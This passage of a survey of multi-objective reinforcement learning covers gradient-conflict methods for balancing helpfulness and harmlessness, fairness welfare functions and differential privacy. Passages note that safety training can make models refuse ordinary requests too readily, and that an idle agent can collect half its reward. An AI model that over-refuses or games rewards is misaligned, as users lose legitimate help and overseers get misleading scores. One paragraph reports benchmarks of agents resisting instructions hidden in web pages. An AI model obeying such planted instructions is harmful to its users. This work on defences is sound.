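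Their remedy, CorrGRPO, replaces the standard deviation with a number computed only from the correlations between rewards. In that example it makes every advantage about 1.7 times larger. This changes how much the prompt counts relative to others, but not the order of the answers or the direction in which the prompt pushes the model, so it can't correct a badly scaled sum. In the table above, where helpfulness and safety are strongly negatively correlated, the CorrGRPO formula would raise the advantage of the unsafe answer A from 1.52 to about 5.8. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct misspecified rewards and that the result still depends on the chosen weights.

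With sensible weights, the method did well in their tests. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, on 2,641 problems and measured the share of problems solved on four benchmarks. CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. CorrGRPO also beat GRPO by 1.8 to 2.7 points when they trained three models to call software tools correctly.

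In the third test, the objectives conflict because an agent must complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the web pages or files it reads. It earns one point for each, so an agent that does nothing still collects half the reward. On a benchmark outside the training data, with no attack present, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 65% of tasks before training, 30% after GRPO and 60% after CorrGRPO. On another benchmark, the GRPO agent was also less secure than the CorrGRPO agent, with attacks succeeding 13.5% of the time against 6.2%. On a score that combines usefulness and security, the model fell from 42.0 before training to 31.4 after GRPO, but rose to 47.9 after CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO's advantage over GRPO was much smaller for the other two models, at 3.3 and 1.3 points.

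### When updates conflict

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. The *gradient* of an objective is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which a small step raises the objective fastest. The *dot product* of a step and the gradient is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A small step improves the objective if this dot product is positive and worsens it if negative. Two gradients conflict if their dot product with each other is negative.

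A network with two parameters might have the gradient $g_1 = (4, 0)$ for helpfulness and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ for harmlessness. Their dot product is $4 \times (-1) + 0 \times 1 = -4$, so they conflict. Adding them gives the step (3, 1), which raises helpfulness by 12 and lowers harmlessness by 2, in units of the step size. The sum favors helpfulness because its gradient is longer, even though some steps would improve both objectives.

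One way to find such a step is to remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$\tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1 = (-1, 1) + \tfrac{4}{16}(4, 0) = (0, 1)$$

The same operation turns $g_1$ into $(4, 0) + \tfrac{4}{2}(-1, 1) = (2, 2)$. It *projects* each gradient onto the line at right angles to the other. If one objective has priority, the developer leaves its gradient unchanged and projects only the other one.

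| Rule | Step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 |
| Project both | (2, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| Harmlessness has priority | (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Helpfulness has priority | (4, 1) | 16 | −3 |

With two objectives, projecting both gradients makes neither objective worse if the step is small enough. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and the model does not change, because no step improves both objectives. Giving one objective priority protects only that objective, so when helpfulness comes first, harmlessness falls by even more than it does from simply adding the gradients.

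Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use these rules in *ORPG*, projecting both gradients when they train for helpfulness and harmlessness, and giving correctness priority over brevity when they train for mathematics. They also adjust gradients that do not conflict. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, the shorter one has little effect on the sum, although both point in roughly the same direction. ORPG moves this ratio part of the way towards its square root, three to one, and moves it further the more closely the two gradients align.

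This second adjustment mattered more. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a standard set of instructions and scored the results for usefulness and harmlessness. Without the adjustment for compatible gradients, usefulness fell by 0.38 points and harmlessness by 0.19. Without the projection, they fell by only 0.03 and 0.05. The gradients agreed for most of the training, and in the versions that lacked the adjustment they never conflicted. In this experiment, at least, much of the apparent clash between usefulness and harmlessness came from one gradient overwhelming another that pointed in a similar direction.

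In mathematics, ORPG raised average accuracy by 1.1 points over the untrained model, to 66.7%, and shortened answers by 19.3%. GRPO, GDPO and a related method reduced accuracy to between 59% and 61%, but their answers were much shorter, at about 1,400 to 1,600 tokens compared with 2,554 for ORPG. Someone who pays by the token might prefer one of those models, so the difference is partly a trade-off between accuracy and length.

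### Conflict-averse updates without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does not use a reward model. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against the starting model. It is not strictly reinforcement learning, because the model does not write answers and collect rewards as it trains. Objectives can still conflict, and the conflict is sometimes easier to see. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 92,858 pairs of summaries in which people judged the longer summary better in 60% of cases. For a developer who wants summaries that are both good and short, the two objectives therefore conflict on most of the data.

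Chen and colleagues correct the weighted average of the gradients to favour the objective that would improve least, as Gu and colleagues did with their simulated robots. They found that this correction can favour that objective too much. If a user puts 80% of the weight on quality and 20% on brevity, the correction may consist mostly of the brevity gradient. They therefore cap each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight. For example, a correction of 30% quality and 70% brevity becomes 30 parts quality to 20 parts brevity, or 60% to 40%.

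In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B, two earlier methods usually improved the more heavily weighted summary objective at the expense of the other, while the new method improved both. The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were more mixed. Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models with each method and had GPT-5.1 choose between the new method's answers and those of each earlier method. At equal weights, the new method won between 47% and 71% of the comparisons, falling slightly below half in three of the eight match-ups. When users put most of the weight on harmlessness, models trained with the new method tended to be slightly less harmless and much more helpful than those trained with the earlier methods.

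A theorem in the paper shows that wherever this method settles, the weighted sum of the losses has zero gradient. The ordinary weighted method also stops at such points. In a large network with many of them, handling conflicts may well lead the model to a better stopping point, but it can't reach compromises where no weighted sum could settle.

### Mixing policies

Liang and colleagues object to merging the rewards before each update, because the objectives then compete for the same change to the parameters. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and another to imitate answers that fail on any reward. The policies share one network and differ in a short learned prefix placed after the question. To choose the next token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward-specific policies' scores for each candidate and subtracts a small multiple of the failure-imitating policy's score.

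Suppose the first word of a reply can be "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpfulness policy scores "Sure" 2 points higher, the harmlessness policy scores "Sorry" 3 points higher, and the failure policy, whose score is subtracted, scores "Sure" 1 point higher. With weights of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, "Sure" leads by $1.4 - 1.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, which gives it a probability of 52%. The user can swap the first two weights without retraining, and "Sorry" then leads by 1.4, which lowers the probability of "Sure" to 20%.

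When Liang and colleagues gave one of three rewards a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25, the measure for the favoured reward was highest each time. Their results followed the weights better than those of some game-playing agents in an earlier section, though the evidence comes from only three settings. A method from He and colleagues gives similar control by writing the weights into the prompt. They used a toy task where a fisherman divides his time between fish and wood. Nine ordinary training runs with different weights all ended up dominated by one of the two, while their single model came close to the requested split.

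Despite its title, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* still relies on a weighted sum of rewards. Liang and colleagues derive their mixture as the best policy for that sum minus a penalty for failing on any one reward. If the helpfulness policy would answer a dangerous question and the harmlessness policy would refuse, the weights still determine the outcome. PRISM mainly keeps the policies from interfering with each other while they learn, but it needs memory and computation that grow with the number of rewards.

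PRISM's largest reported gains also need qualification. On science questions, a small DeepSeek model scored 62.7 with PRISM and 45.0 with the best alternative, but most of the difference comes from following the required answer format. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of answers were well formatted with PRISM, against at most 28% with the alternatives, while accuracy was 33% against 31%. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the paper reports a lead of 8.0 points. However, it gives one of the averages behind that figure as 58.45, when the three underlying results average 47.62. Using 47.62 would reduce the lead to 2.6 points. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the lead was 0.6 points.

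### Changing the questions

The other methods keep the training prompts as they are. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the prompts cause the conflict. If a prompt asks only for something dangerous, a safe answer is usually a refusal, and refusals score badly on helpfulness. They sampled up to 64 answers to each safety prompt, and more than 30% of the answers still got the lowest of five helpfulness scores. Training on the best and worst of 64 answers gave a helpfulness win rate of 54%, the same as training on the best and worst of 16.

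Their method, MORA, finds such prompts and has a language model merge each one with a question of a different kind. In an invented example, a request for help breaking into a neighbour's flat also asks which locks resist burglars. A good reply declines the first part and answers the second, so the model can learn to do both in one answer. MORA writes several merged versions of each prompt and samples answers to each version. It keeps a version only if some answers are acceptable on safety and others are not. From those, it picks the version with the widest gap in helpfulness between the best acceptable answer and the worst unacceptable one, and uses those two answers as a pair in ordinary DPO training.

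Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 such examples and compared the result with methods that change the loss, select data or merge finished models. When they trained Llama 3 for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in turn, their method, MORA, scored 76.6%, 99.7% and 72.5%, compared with 71.6%, 87.3% and 66.6% for the best competing method overall.

### How much of the trade-off remains

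Three of the papers report scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the highest score any competing method achieved on each, even when these come from different methods.

| Source | Model | Best competing scores (helpful, harmless) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 5.17, 6.46 | 5.59, 6.90 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 3.62, 4.62 | 3.72, 4.72 |
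| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3, both objectives trained together | 75.0%, 95.0% | 79.1%, 96.5% |

(The first two rows are averages over the same three test sets, but the models differ, so the rows can't be compared with each other. The two MORA percentages average 87.8, not 86.7 as the paper has it, so its lead is slightly larger than reported.)

In each row the new method beats the best competing score on both objectives. The older methods' policies were therefore not Pareto-optimal, and the training method or the data caused some of the loss in helpfulness that developers had accepted for safety. Fang and colleagues improved both scores without changing the prompts. This counts against the claim by Huang and colleagues that the conflict fundamentally stems from prompts, which seem to be one of several causes.

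The way these tests measure harm makes such joint gains possible. Huang and colleagues measure harmlessness on a set of dangerous requests and helpfulness on a separate set of ordinary ones, so a model can refuse everything in the first set and answer everything in the second. A trade-off appears when the model fails to tell the two apart, for instance because safety training has taught it to refuse too readily, and better training can fix that. When a user asks for instructions to build a bomb, however, the model may do more harm the more fully it complies, and no gradient rule or rewritten training prompt changes that. Questions about medicine doses or computer security lie between these cases, and scores averaged over a test set don't show how a method handles them.

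The sizes of the gains are also uncertain. All the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the models most people use. Most of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from automatic judges. In the test by Fang and colleagues, these judges appear to be the same two models that supplied the training reward, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning what those two models score highly. The ranking of the competing methods also differs between papers. GDPO was slightly better than GRPO on both scores in the test by Fang and colleagues, but no better, or slightly worse, in the one by Liang and colleagues.

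None of these papers trains a model for fairness, privacy or transparency. Their objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness, correctness, security, format, speed, brevity, and the quality and faithfulness of summaries. Hu and colleagues come closest to privacy, using a benchmark in which attackers try to make an agent hand over a user's data. These attacks succeeded less often after CorrGRPO than after GRPO (5.4% against 10.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model), but the benchmark measures resistance to theft and doesn't cover what the model may reveal unprompted or has memorised from its training data. Liang and colleagues come closest to transparency, with a format rule in their science test that requires the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. The model earns the format reward for putting text in the right place, whether or not that text explains how it reached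 the answer. Nothing in the papers comes as close to fairness. Preference training can also have side effects on bias and privacy that a harmlessness score may miss.

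## Fairness as a rule for combining people's returns

A vector reward suits fairness because the designer can give each person or group a separate component. The hospital rota had a single number for fairness, the gap between the nurses with the most and fewest nights, which left out everyone in between. Suppose instead that each nurse has her own return, such as the number of her requests that are granted. The utility function then scores the whole list of returns. Economists call such a function a *welfare function*, and they have long disagreed about which one is fair.

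### Four ways to judge a distribution

Here are three policies, with the average number of requests that each grants to two nurses in a year.

| Returns | Sum | Minimum | Nash product | Gini function, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 12 | 2 | 20 | 4.4 | (2, 12) |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 25 | 5.0 | (5, 10) |
| (7, 5) | 12 | 5 | 35 | 5.6 | (5, 12) |

The sum ranks (10, 2) above (5, 5) and level with (7, 5). The *minimum* counts only the worst-off person, so it ranks (5, 5) and (7, 5) equally, although the second policy grants one nurse two more requests and the other no fewer.

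The *Nash product* multiplies the returns. Doubling anyone's return doubles the product, so an extra request raises it more when it goes to someone who has few. If the hospital recorded one nurse's requests in half-days, every product would double and the order of the policies would stay the same. No other column in the table has this advantage. The product only makes sense for positive returns, though, and a single zero makes it zero however much everyone else receives.

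Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, use a family of functions that connects the sum, the Nash product and the minimum. It adds up $u(x)$ over all the people, where $x$ is a person's return and

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad u(x) = \log x \quad (\alpha = 1)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain sum. With $\alpha = 1$ it ranks policies in the same order as the Nash product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As $\alpha$ grows, the ranking approaches the one given by the minimum return.

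The *generalised Gini function* sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes their weighted sum, using decreasing weights that add up to 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, (10, 2) scores $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.4$, while (5, 5) scores 5. The larger weight always goes to whichever nurse is worse off, whereas an ordinary weighted sum gives each nurse a fixed weight. Someone still has to choose the weights, and (10, 2) beats (5, 5) if the weight on the worse-off nurse is below 0.625.

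*Lorenz dominance* compares policies without using weights. A policy's Lorenz vector lists the running totals of its returns, sorted from lowest to highest, so (10, 2) becomes (2, 12), where 2 is the worse-off nurse's return and 12 is the total for both nurses. A policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. So (7, 5) dominates (10, 2), but (5, 5) doesn't, because it gives the worse-off nurse more but has a lower total.

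Moving three requests from the better-off nurse to the other turns (10, 2) into (7, 5). Under the Pigou–Dalton principle in economics, such a transfer is an improvement as long as it doesn't reverse who is better off. Gini functions also satisfy this principle, because they are weighted sums of the Lorenz vector's components. For example, the score of (10, 2) is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 12 = 4.4$, where 0.4 is the difference between the two weights. Both multipliers are positive because the weights decrease, so whenever one policy Lorenz-dominates another, every Gini function gives it a higher score.

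### Sharing out a transport line

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a problem where each component of the reward belongs to a group of residents. An agent draws a public transport line across a grid map of Xi'an, China (841 cells) or Amsterdam (1,645 cells). The researchers divided the cells into two to ten equal groups by average house price. Whenever the agent extends the line, each group's reward is the percentage of its forecast travel demand that the new stretch satisfies.

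Their network takes the agent's position, a target return for each group and the number of steps left, and learns by imitating the best episodes collected so far. An earlier method, Pareto Conditioned Networks, works the same way but keeps episodes close to the Pareto-optimal ones. The new method keeps those close to the *Lorenz front*, the set of results that no other result Lorenz-dominates. The Lorenz front is usually much smaller than the Pareto front because it excludes lines like (10, 2) when the agent has found a (7, 5).

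Michailidis and colleagues trained each method for at most 30,000 steps with five random seeds. With ten groups in Xi'an, the Pareto method produced more than sixty policies and the basic Lorenz method fewer than ten. For every number of groups, the Lorenz method did better on a measure that multiplies the total return by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. This was expected, because they designed the method to do well on this measure. More surprisingly, it also did better on hypervolume with more than four groups and on expected utility with more than six, though neither measure is meant to favour equality. This is probably because the number of Pareto-optimal lines grows so fast with the number of groups that the Pareto method can't learn them all. They report that the Lorenz method also scaled better in Amsterdam.

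Lorenz dominance can still accept a very unequal policy. A line worth (8, 0) has the Lorenz vector (0, 8), and a line worth (3, 4) has (3, 7). Neither dominates the other, because the first line's total is higher by 1, even though it leaves one group with nothing. One remedy is to divide the highest episode total so far equally among the groups and keep the episodes closest to that target, here (4, 4).

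A planner may also want a looser standard. For this they compare policies on the blend

$$\lambda\,\sigma(v) + (1-\lambda)\,L(v)$$

where $\sigma(v)$ is the sorted return vector, $L(v)$ is the Lorenz vector and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ this is Lorenz dominance. A line worth (8, 5) has the blend $(5,\ 13 - 5\lambda)$ and a line worth (10, 2) has $(2,\ 12 - 2\lambda)$, so the first dominates the second only up to $\lambda = 1/3$. Above that, the planner gets to see both. The setting has no obvious meaning for a resident of Xi'an, but it is one number, however many groups there are.

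### Unknown weights, fixed data and finished policies

Siddique and colleagues study the case where the Gini weights have not been chosen before training. They feed the weights into the network, as other methods do with ordinary weights, and have the agent choose the action with the best Gini score. A second version also keeps track of the rewards so far, and a third chooses actions at random with learned probabilities. In three simulated tasks, with five seeds each, their methods got higher Gini scores than three earlier multi-objective methods. None of the earlier methods was designed for fairness, so the comparison mainly shows that training on a Gini function raises the Gini score.

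They also prove that some policy that is optimal for a weighted sum achieves the highest Gini score, but only if the agent may act at random. In the delivery example, with Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the coin toss between the two workers has the highest score, 2, and is also tied for optimal under an equally weighted sum. Without random choices, the best policy would be to split every job, which scores 1.5 and is not optimal for any weighted sum.

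The test on new preferences is hard to interpret. An agent managed populations of sea otters and the abalones they eat under the weights (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and kept the two populations more equal than a rival did. But a Gini function gives the larger weight to whichever species is worse off. If the weights are sorted to do this, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) are the same preference, and if they aren't, (0.1, 0.9) favours inequality by giving the larger weight to the better-off species.

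Many organisations have records of past decisions but can't let an agent experiment on people. FairDICE, a method by Kim and colleagues, trains on such a fixed dataset. It maximises a welfare function minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour in the data, and adjusts a weight on each objective as it learns. For the Nash product, this weight is one divided by the objective's return, so the objective with the lowest return gets the largest weight. With a plain weighted sum, even the right weights can leave many policies tied, as the delivery example showed. The penalty breaks the tie because only one of the tied policies is closest to the data.

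In a small test with three goals, FairDICE learned from 300 episodes of random wandering through four rooms. An agent trained for the highest total return favoured the nearest goal and collected 0.086. The agent trained on the Nash product collected 0.082 but divided it almost equally among the goals. It scored 0.996 on Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal, while the other agent scored 0.5. On simulated robots, FairDICE matched or beat the Nash scores of three methods that need weights, even after each was tuned over 30 settings. But FairDICE can't make up for poor data. If the records contain hardly any good decisions for one group, the penalty keeps the agent close to the bad ones.

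Retraining an agent that is already in use may be too expensive. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a small second network to estimate how much each action would add to the Gini score, given what everyone has received so far. The agent multiplies this estimate by a chosen strength, multiplies the action's original probability by the exponential of the result, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a harvesting agent heads for melons with probability 90% and for apples with probability 10%, and the estimates are −1 for melons and +1 for apples. At a strength of 1, the probability of apples rises to 45%. If it had started at 0.1%, it would rise only to 0.7%.

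That probably explains a poor result in their hardest test, where the agent gathers four crops and fairness means balanced harvests.

| Agent | Total reward | Worst-off crop | Best-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same policy, adjusted afterwards | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

Siddique and colleagues describe the adjusted policies as both fair and efficient, but the adjustment left the worst-off crop with practically nothing. Training for fairness from the start wasn't reliable either. With two other learning algorithms, it left the worst-off crop at 0.00 and 0.05. The adjustment worked much better with the otters and abalones, where it produced the highest minimum populations. (There is also a gap in the theory. They say that fairness requires the welfare of average returns, but their theorem covers the average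 welfare of single episodes.)

Most of these tests involve species, crops, kinds of treasure or a robot's speed and energy use. They show that an algorithm can balance several numbers, but picking too few berries, for example, is not unfair to anyone. A Gini function treats all components alike, and this impartiality is only plausible when they stand for people with equal claims. The transport study comes closest to that, though a group's percentage does not measure how badly its members need a train.

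### Fairness of decisions

A rejected job applicant may not care about total returns at all. She wants to know whether the company would have hired a man with the same record. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, bring together several definitions of fairness that concern decisions:

- *Demographic parity*, or statistical parity: each group gets the favourable decision at the same rate.
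- *Individual fairness*: people who are alike in relevant ways have similar chances.
- *Counterfactual fairness*: a person would have been treated the same if she had belonged to another group.

Demographic parity becomes a gap between the groups' returns if each hire counts as 1 and each group's total is divided by its number of applicants. This gap isn't a welfare function, because it shrinks when the favoured group does worse, and a company that hires nobody satisfies demographic parity perfectly. The other two definitions can't be calculated from the returns. Individual fairness depends on the policy's probability of hiring each applicant. Counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened if an applicant's gender had been different, so the designer needs a causal model of how gender affects everything else in the application.

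Cimpean and colleagues make such definitions usable by keeping a history of the agent's decisions and computing a score from a window of recent ones. If the agent has hired 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, its score for demographic parity is −0.10, where 0 is perfect. Each definition becomes another objective alongside performance. To compute these scores, the agent has to know who belongs to which group, which makes privacy harder to protect. Some definitions also need facts that a real company never learns. *Equal opportunity* requires that qualified men and women have the same chance of being hired, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

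They tested the framework in two simulations where such facts are available. One simulates job applicants drawn from Belgian population statistics, and the other simulates credit card transactions modelled on real ones. They report fairer policies with a minor loss in performance. They also found that a policy can be fair to groups without being fair to individuals, and vice versa.

An agent can satisfy several group fairness definitions at once and still be unfair to a subgroup. Suppose 100 Belgian men, 100 Belgian women, 100 foreign men and 100 foreign women apply, and the agent hires 20 Belgian women and 20 foreign men. Men and women have the same hiring rate, and so do Belgians and foreigners, but no foreign woman is hired.

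*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a fairness penalty to PPO to produce Fair-PPO. In its berry-growing game, half the agents can move only every second turn, which represents an impairment. One term of the penalty measures the gap between the two groups' rewards so far, and the other measures the gap in their expected future rewards. With different weights on the two terms, the penalty reduced what the paper calls demographic disparity, here a gap in rewards, by up to 50 to 60% compared with ordinary PPO. The table lists the four policies with the lowest disparity, and its last column divides the disparity by the share of reward that the faster agents kept.

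| Change in faster agents' reward | Change in slower agents' reward | Disparity | Disparity divided by share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −56% | −53% | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| −52% | −50% | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| −47% | −47% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| −45% | −44% | 0.29 | 0.53 |

La Malfa and colleagues consider it a merit that both groups give up a similar share. But if every agent's reward falls by half, the gap between any two agents also falls by half, and the slower agents are as far behind in relative terms as before. The last column is almost constant, which suggests that much of the improvement came about this way. All four rules from the start of this section would rank ordinary PPO higher here, because both groups are better off under it.

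Counterfactual fairness improved less. To measure it, they compared games in which every agent was slow with otherwise identical games in which none was. Only policies with strong penalties beat ordinary PPO on this measure. They suggest that the penalty is less effective when the two groups never meet in the same game.

### Fairness in every single choice

An agent makes most of its bad decisions while it is still learning. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, require fairness during that time as well. The agent must never give a worse action a higher probability than a better one, where "better" means a higher long-term reward. If two actions are equally good, they must have equal probabilities. The best policy obeys this rule, but a learning agent doesn't yet know which actions are better, and the rule must hold, with high probability, from the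 first step.

The proof uses a chain of states in which the agent can go right, to the next state, or left, back to the start. All states give the same reward except perhaps the last, which may give more. If the last state gives the same reward as the others, left and right are equally good everywhere, and the agent has to choose each half the time. If it gives more, right is better everywhere. The agent can't tell which case it is in until it reaches the last state, so until then it has to choose left or right with equal probability at every step.

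An agent that follows the fairness rule needs ten heads in a row to cross a chain of 11 states, which takes 2,046 coin tosses on average. With 21 states it needs about 2.1 million tosses, and with 31 about 2.1 billion. An agent without the rule would try going right 30 times. The time that exact fairness requires therefore grows exponentially with the number of states.

Allowing slightly unequal probabilities doesn't remove the problem. With a 55% chance of going right, the agent still needs about 350,000 steps for 21 states. Forbidding only preferences for actions that are *much* worse does help. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for this version. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in how far ahead the agent has to look.

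Whether the rule is fair depends on whose reward it uses. Cimpean and colleagues point out that if the reward measures the benefit to the company, an agent may favour one group of applicants whenever that increases the reward. In fraud detection, the rule could permit more checks on customers from one continent only because fraud is more common there.

### Definitions that exclude one another

Fraud detection also shows why an agent can't satisfy every definition at once. Suppose it examines 1,000 transactions from each of two continents.

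| | Continent 1 | Continent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent transactions | 100 | 20 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Genuine but flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Share of fraud caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent | 50% | 50% |
| Share of genuine transactions flagged | 8.9% | 1.6% |

The agent catches the same share of fraud on both continents. Its flags are also equally likely to be correct on both, which is called *predictive parity*. But an honest customer on the first continent is more than five times as likely to be flagged as one on the second, which violates *predictive equality*, the requirement that this chance be the same. To equalize it without changing anything on the first continent or catching less fraud on the second, the agent would have to flag 87 genuine transactions on the second, and only 16% of flags there would then be correct. Demographic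 parity fails as well, because the agent flags 160 transactions on the first continent and 32 on the second.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that this is a matter of arithmetic:

$$\text{share of genuine flagged} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times c$$

Here $p$ is the share of transactions that are fraudulent, $v$ is the share of flags that are correct and $c$ is the share of fraud caught. If $v$ and $c$ are the same for two groups but $p$ differs, the left-hand side must differ too, unless every flag is correct or the agent catches nothing. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that give each person a risk score. Unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, a given score can't correspond to the same probability of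 guilt in both groups while the average score is also the same for innocent members of each group and the same for guilty members of each group.

No choice of weights or algorithm avoids this. Listing the definitions as separate objectives can still help the company choose. It might learn that it could halve the difference between honest customers if it accepted a few missed frauds, or that another policy is better than its present one on every objective. But as the number of objectives grows, fewer policies dominate one another, as in Xi'an, and almost any policy will look good by some definition. A company could then pick the policy it already wanted and cite the definition that favours it.

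The two theorems take the base rates as given, but a reinforcement learning agent can change them. If extra checks drove fraudsters away from the first continent until both had the same rate, the conflict would disappear, though honest customers there would have put up with more checks in the meantime. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that enforcing a fairness rule at one moment can harm the group it is meant to protect. A bank that grants loans at equal rates across groups may lend to people who then default and find it harder to borrow again. To make an agent take this into account, a designer has to reward it for how the groups fare later as well as for whether today's decisions match.

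## Privacy of the training data and privacy of the actions

An agent that checks its decisions for fairness needs records about people, and it can disclose private information in two ways. If a hospital uses such an agent to schedule nurses, someone who studies the trained policy, or tests it on invented cases, may learn something about a nurse in the old sick-leave records. Colleagues who read this month's rota may also work out who is ill now. Protecting the training data does little to prevent this second kind of disclosure, so a designer has to address each one separately.

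### Hiding one person among the records

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output of an algorithm. Here the algorithm is the whole training procedure $\mathcal{M}$, which makes some random choices, and the output is the trained policy. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of records that differ in one person. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible policies,

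$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceptions. When $\delta$ is zero, swapping one nurse's records for another's can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely with a budget of 0.1, 2.7 times with a budget of 1, and nearly 3,000 times with a budget of 8.

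Training procedures usually meet this bound by adding noise. Suppose the agent needs the number of nurses who fell ill after three nights in a row, and the true count is 40 out of 200. One nurse's records can change that count by at most 1, and noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to hide that change. At a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the noise averages 10, so the agent may put the illness rate at 15% or 25% instead of 20% and choose a worse rota. With 20,000 nurses, the same noise would shift the rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

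A private and a non-private procedure can produce the same policy, so no reward for a finished policy can express this kind of privacy. For example, one procedure might always return policy A, while another returns A if a certain nurse's records are in the data and B if they aren't. The hospital's actual data includes her records, so both procedures return A. But the first has a privacy budget of 0 and no finite budget covers the second, because the formula also depends on what each procedure would have returned with other records.

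### Learning while people watch

Differential privacy is harder to define in reinforcement learning because there is often no fixed set of records. The agent produces part of its own data by acting, so changing one record early in training can alter everything that follows. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (He and Zhou, 2025) therefore treats the data as a set of "users", such as patients or language model prompts. Each user supplies a starting state, and the definition limits the effect of replacing one user.

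If the agent treats patients while it learns, its actions are outputs too. Ordinary differential privacy would then require it to treat a patient almost the same way whatever her illness. Researchers measure the resulting drop in performance as *regret*, the total return the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best policy. He and Zhou (2026) recall in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that a meaningful guarantee of this sort makes regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even for one-step decisions, so the average loss per episode never shrinks to zero.

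*Joint differential privacy* avoids this by applying the same formula only to the final policy and the actions the agent takes for everyone except the person concerned. The guarantee holds even if all the other patients pool what they know, as long as the patient herself doesn't reveal her treatment.

*Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) shows why the definition has to cover what earlier patients see as well as what later ones see. Suppose an agent publishes a running total of how many patients had a certain condition, and adds the same random number to every total. The patients just before and just after Alice can subtract one total they saw from the other, which cancels the random number. Once the later patient removes her own entry, they know whether Alice had the condition. This scheme would satisfy a definition that covered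 only later patients.

*Local differential privacy* is for people who don't trust the operator. Each person randomises her own data before the agent receives them, so the hospital never holds the true records. This usually requires far more noise overall. If 10,000 nurses each add noise of about 1 to their own entry, the error in the total is about 100, whereas a trusted hospital could add noise of 1 to the total. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) uses another variant, which protects the whole series of predictors and policies that the learner releases.

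### What the noise costs

Vietri and colleagues studied environments small enough for the agent to count how often it took each action in each state, what reward it got and where it ended up. Their algorithm keeps these counts with noisy counters and plans from the noisy numbers. It also gives rarely tried actions a bonus, which allows for the noise as well as for the lack of data. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, they put the regret, apart from constants and logarithms, at no more than

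$$H^2\sqrt{SAT} + \frac{SAH^3 + S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}$$

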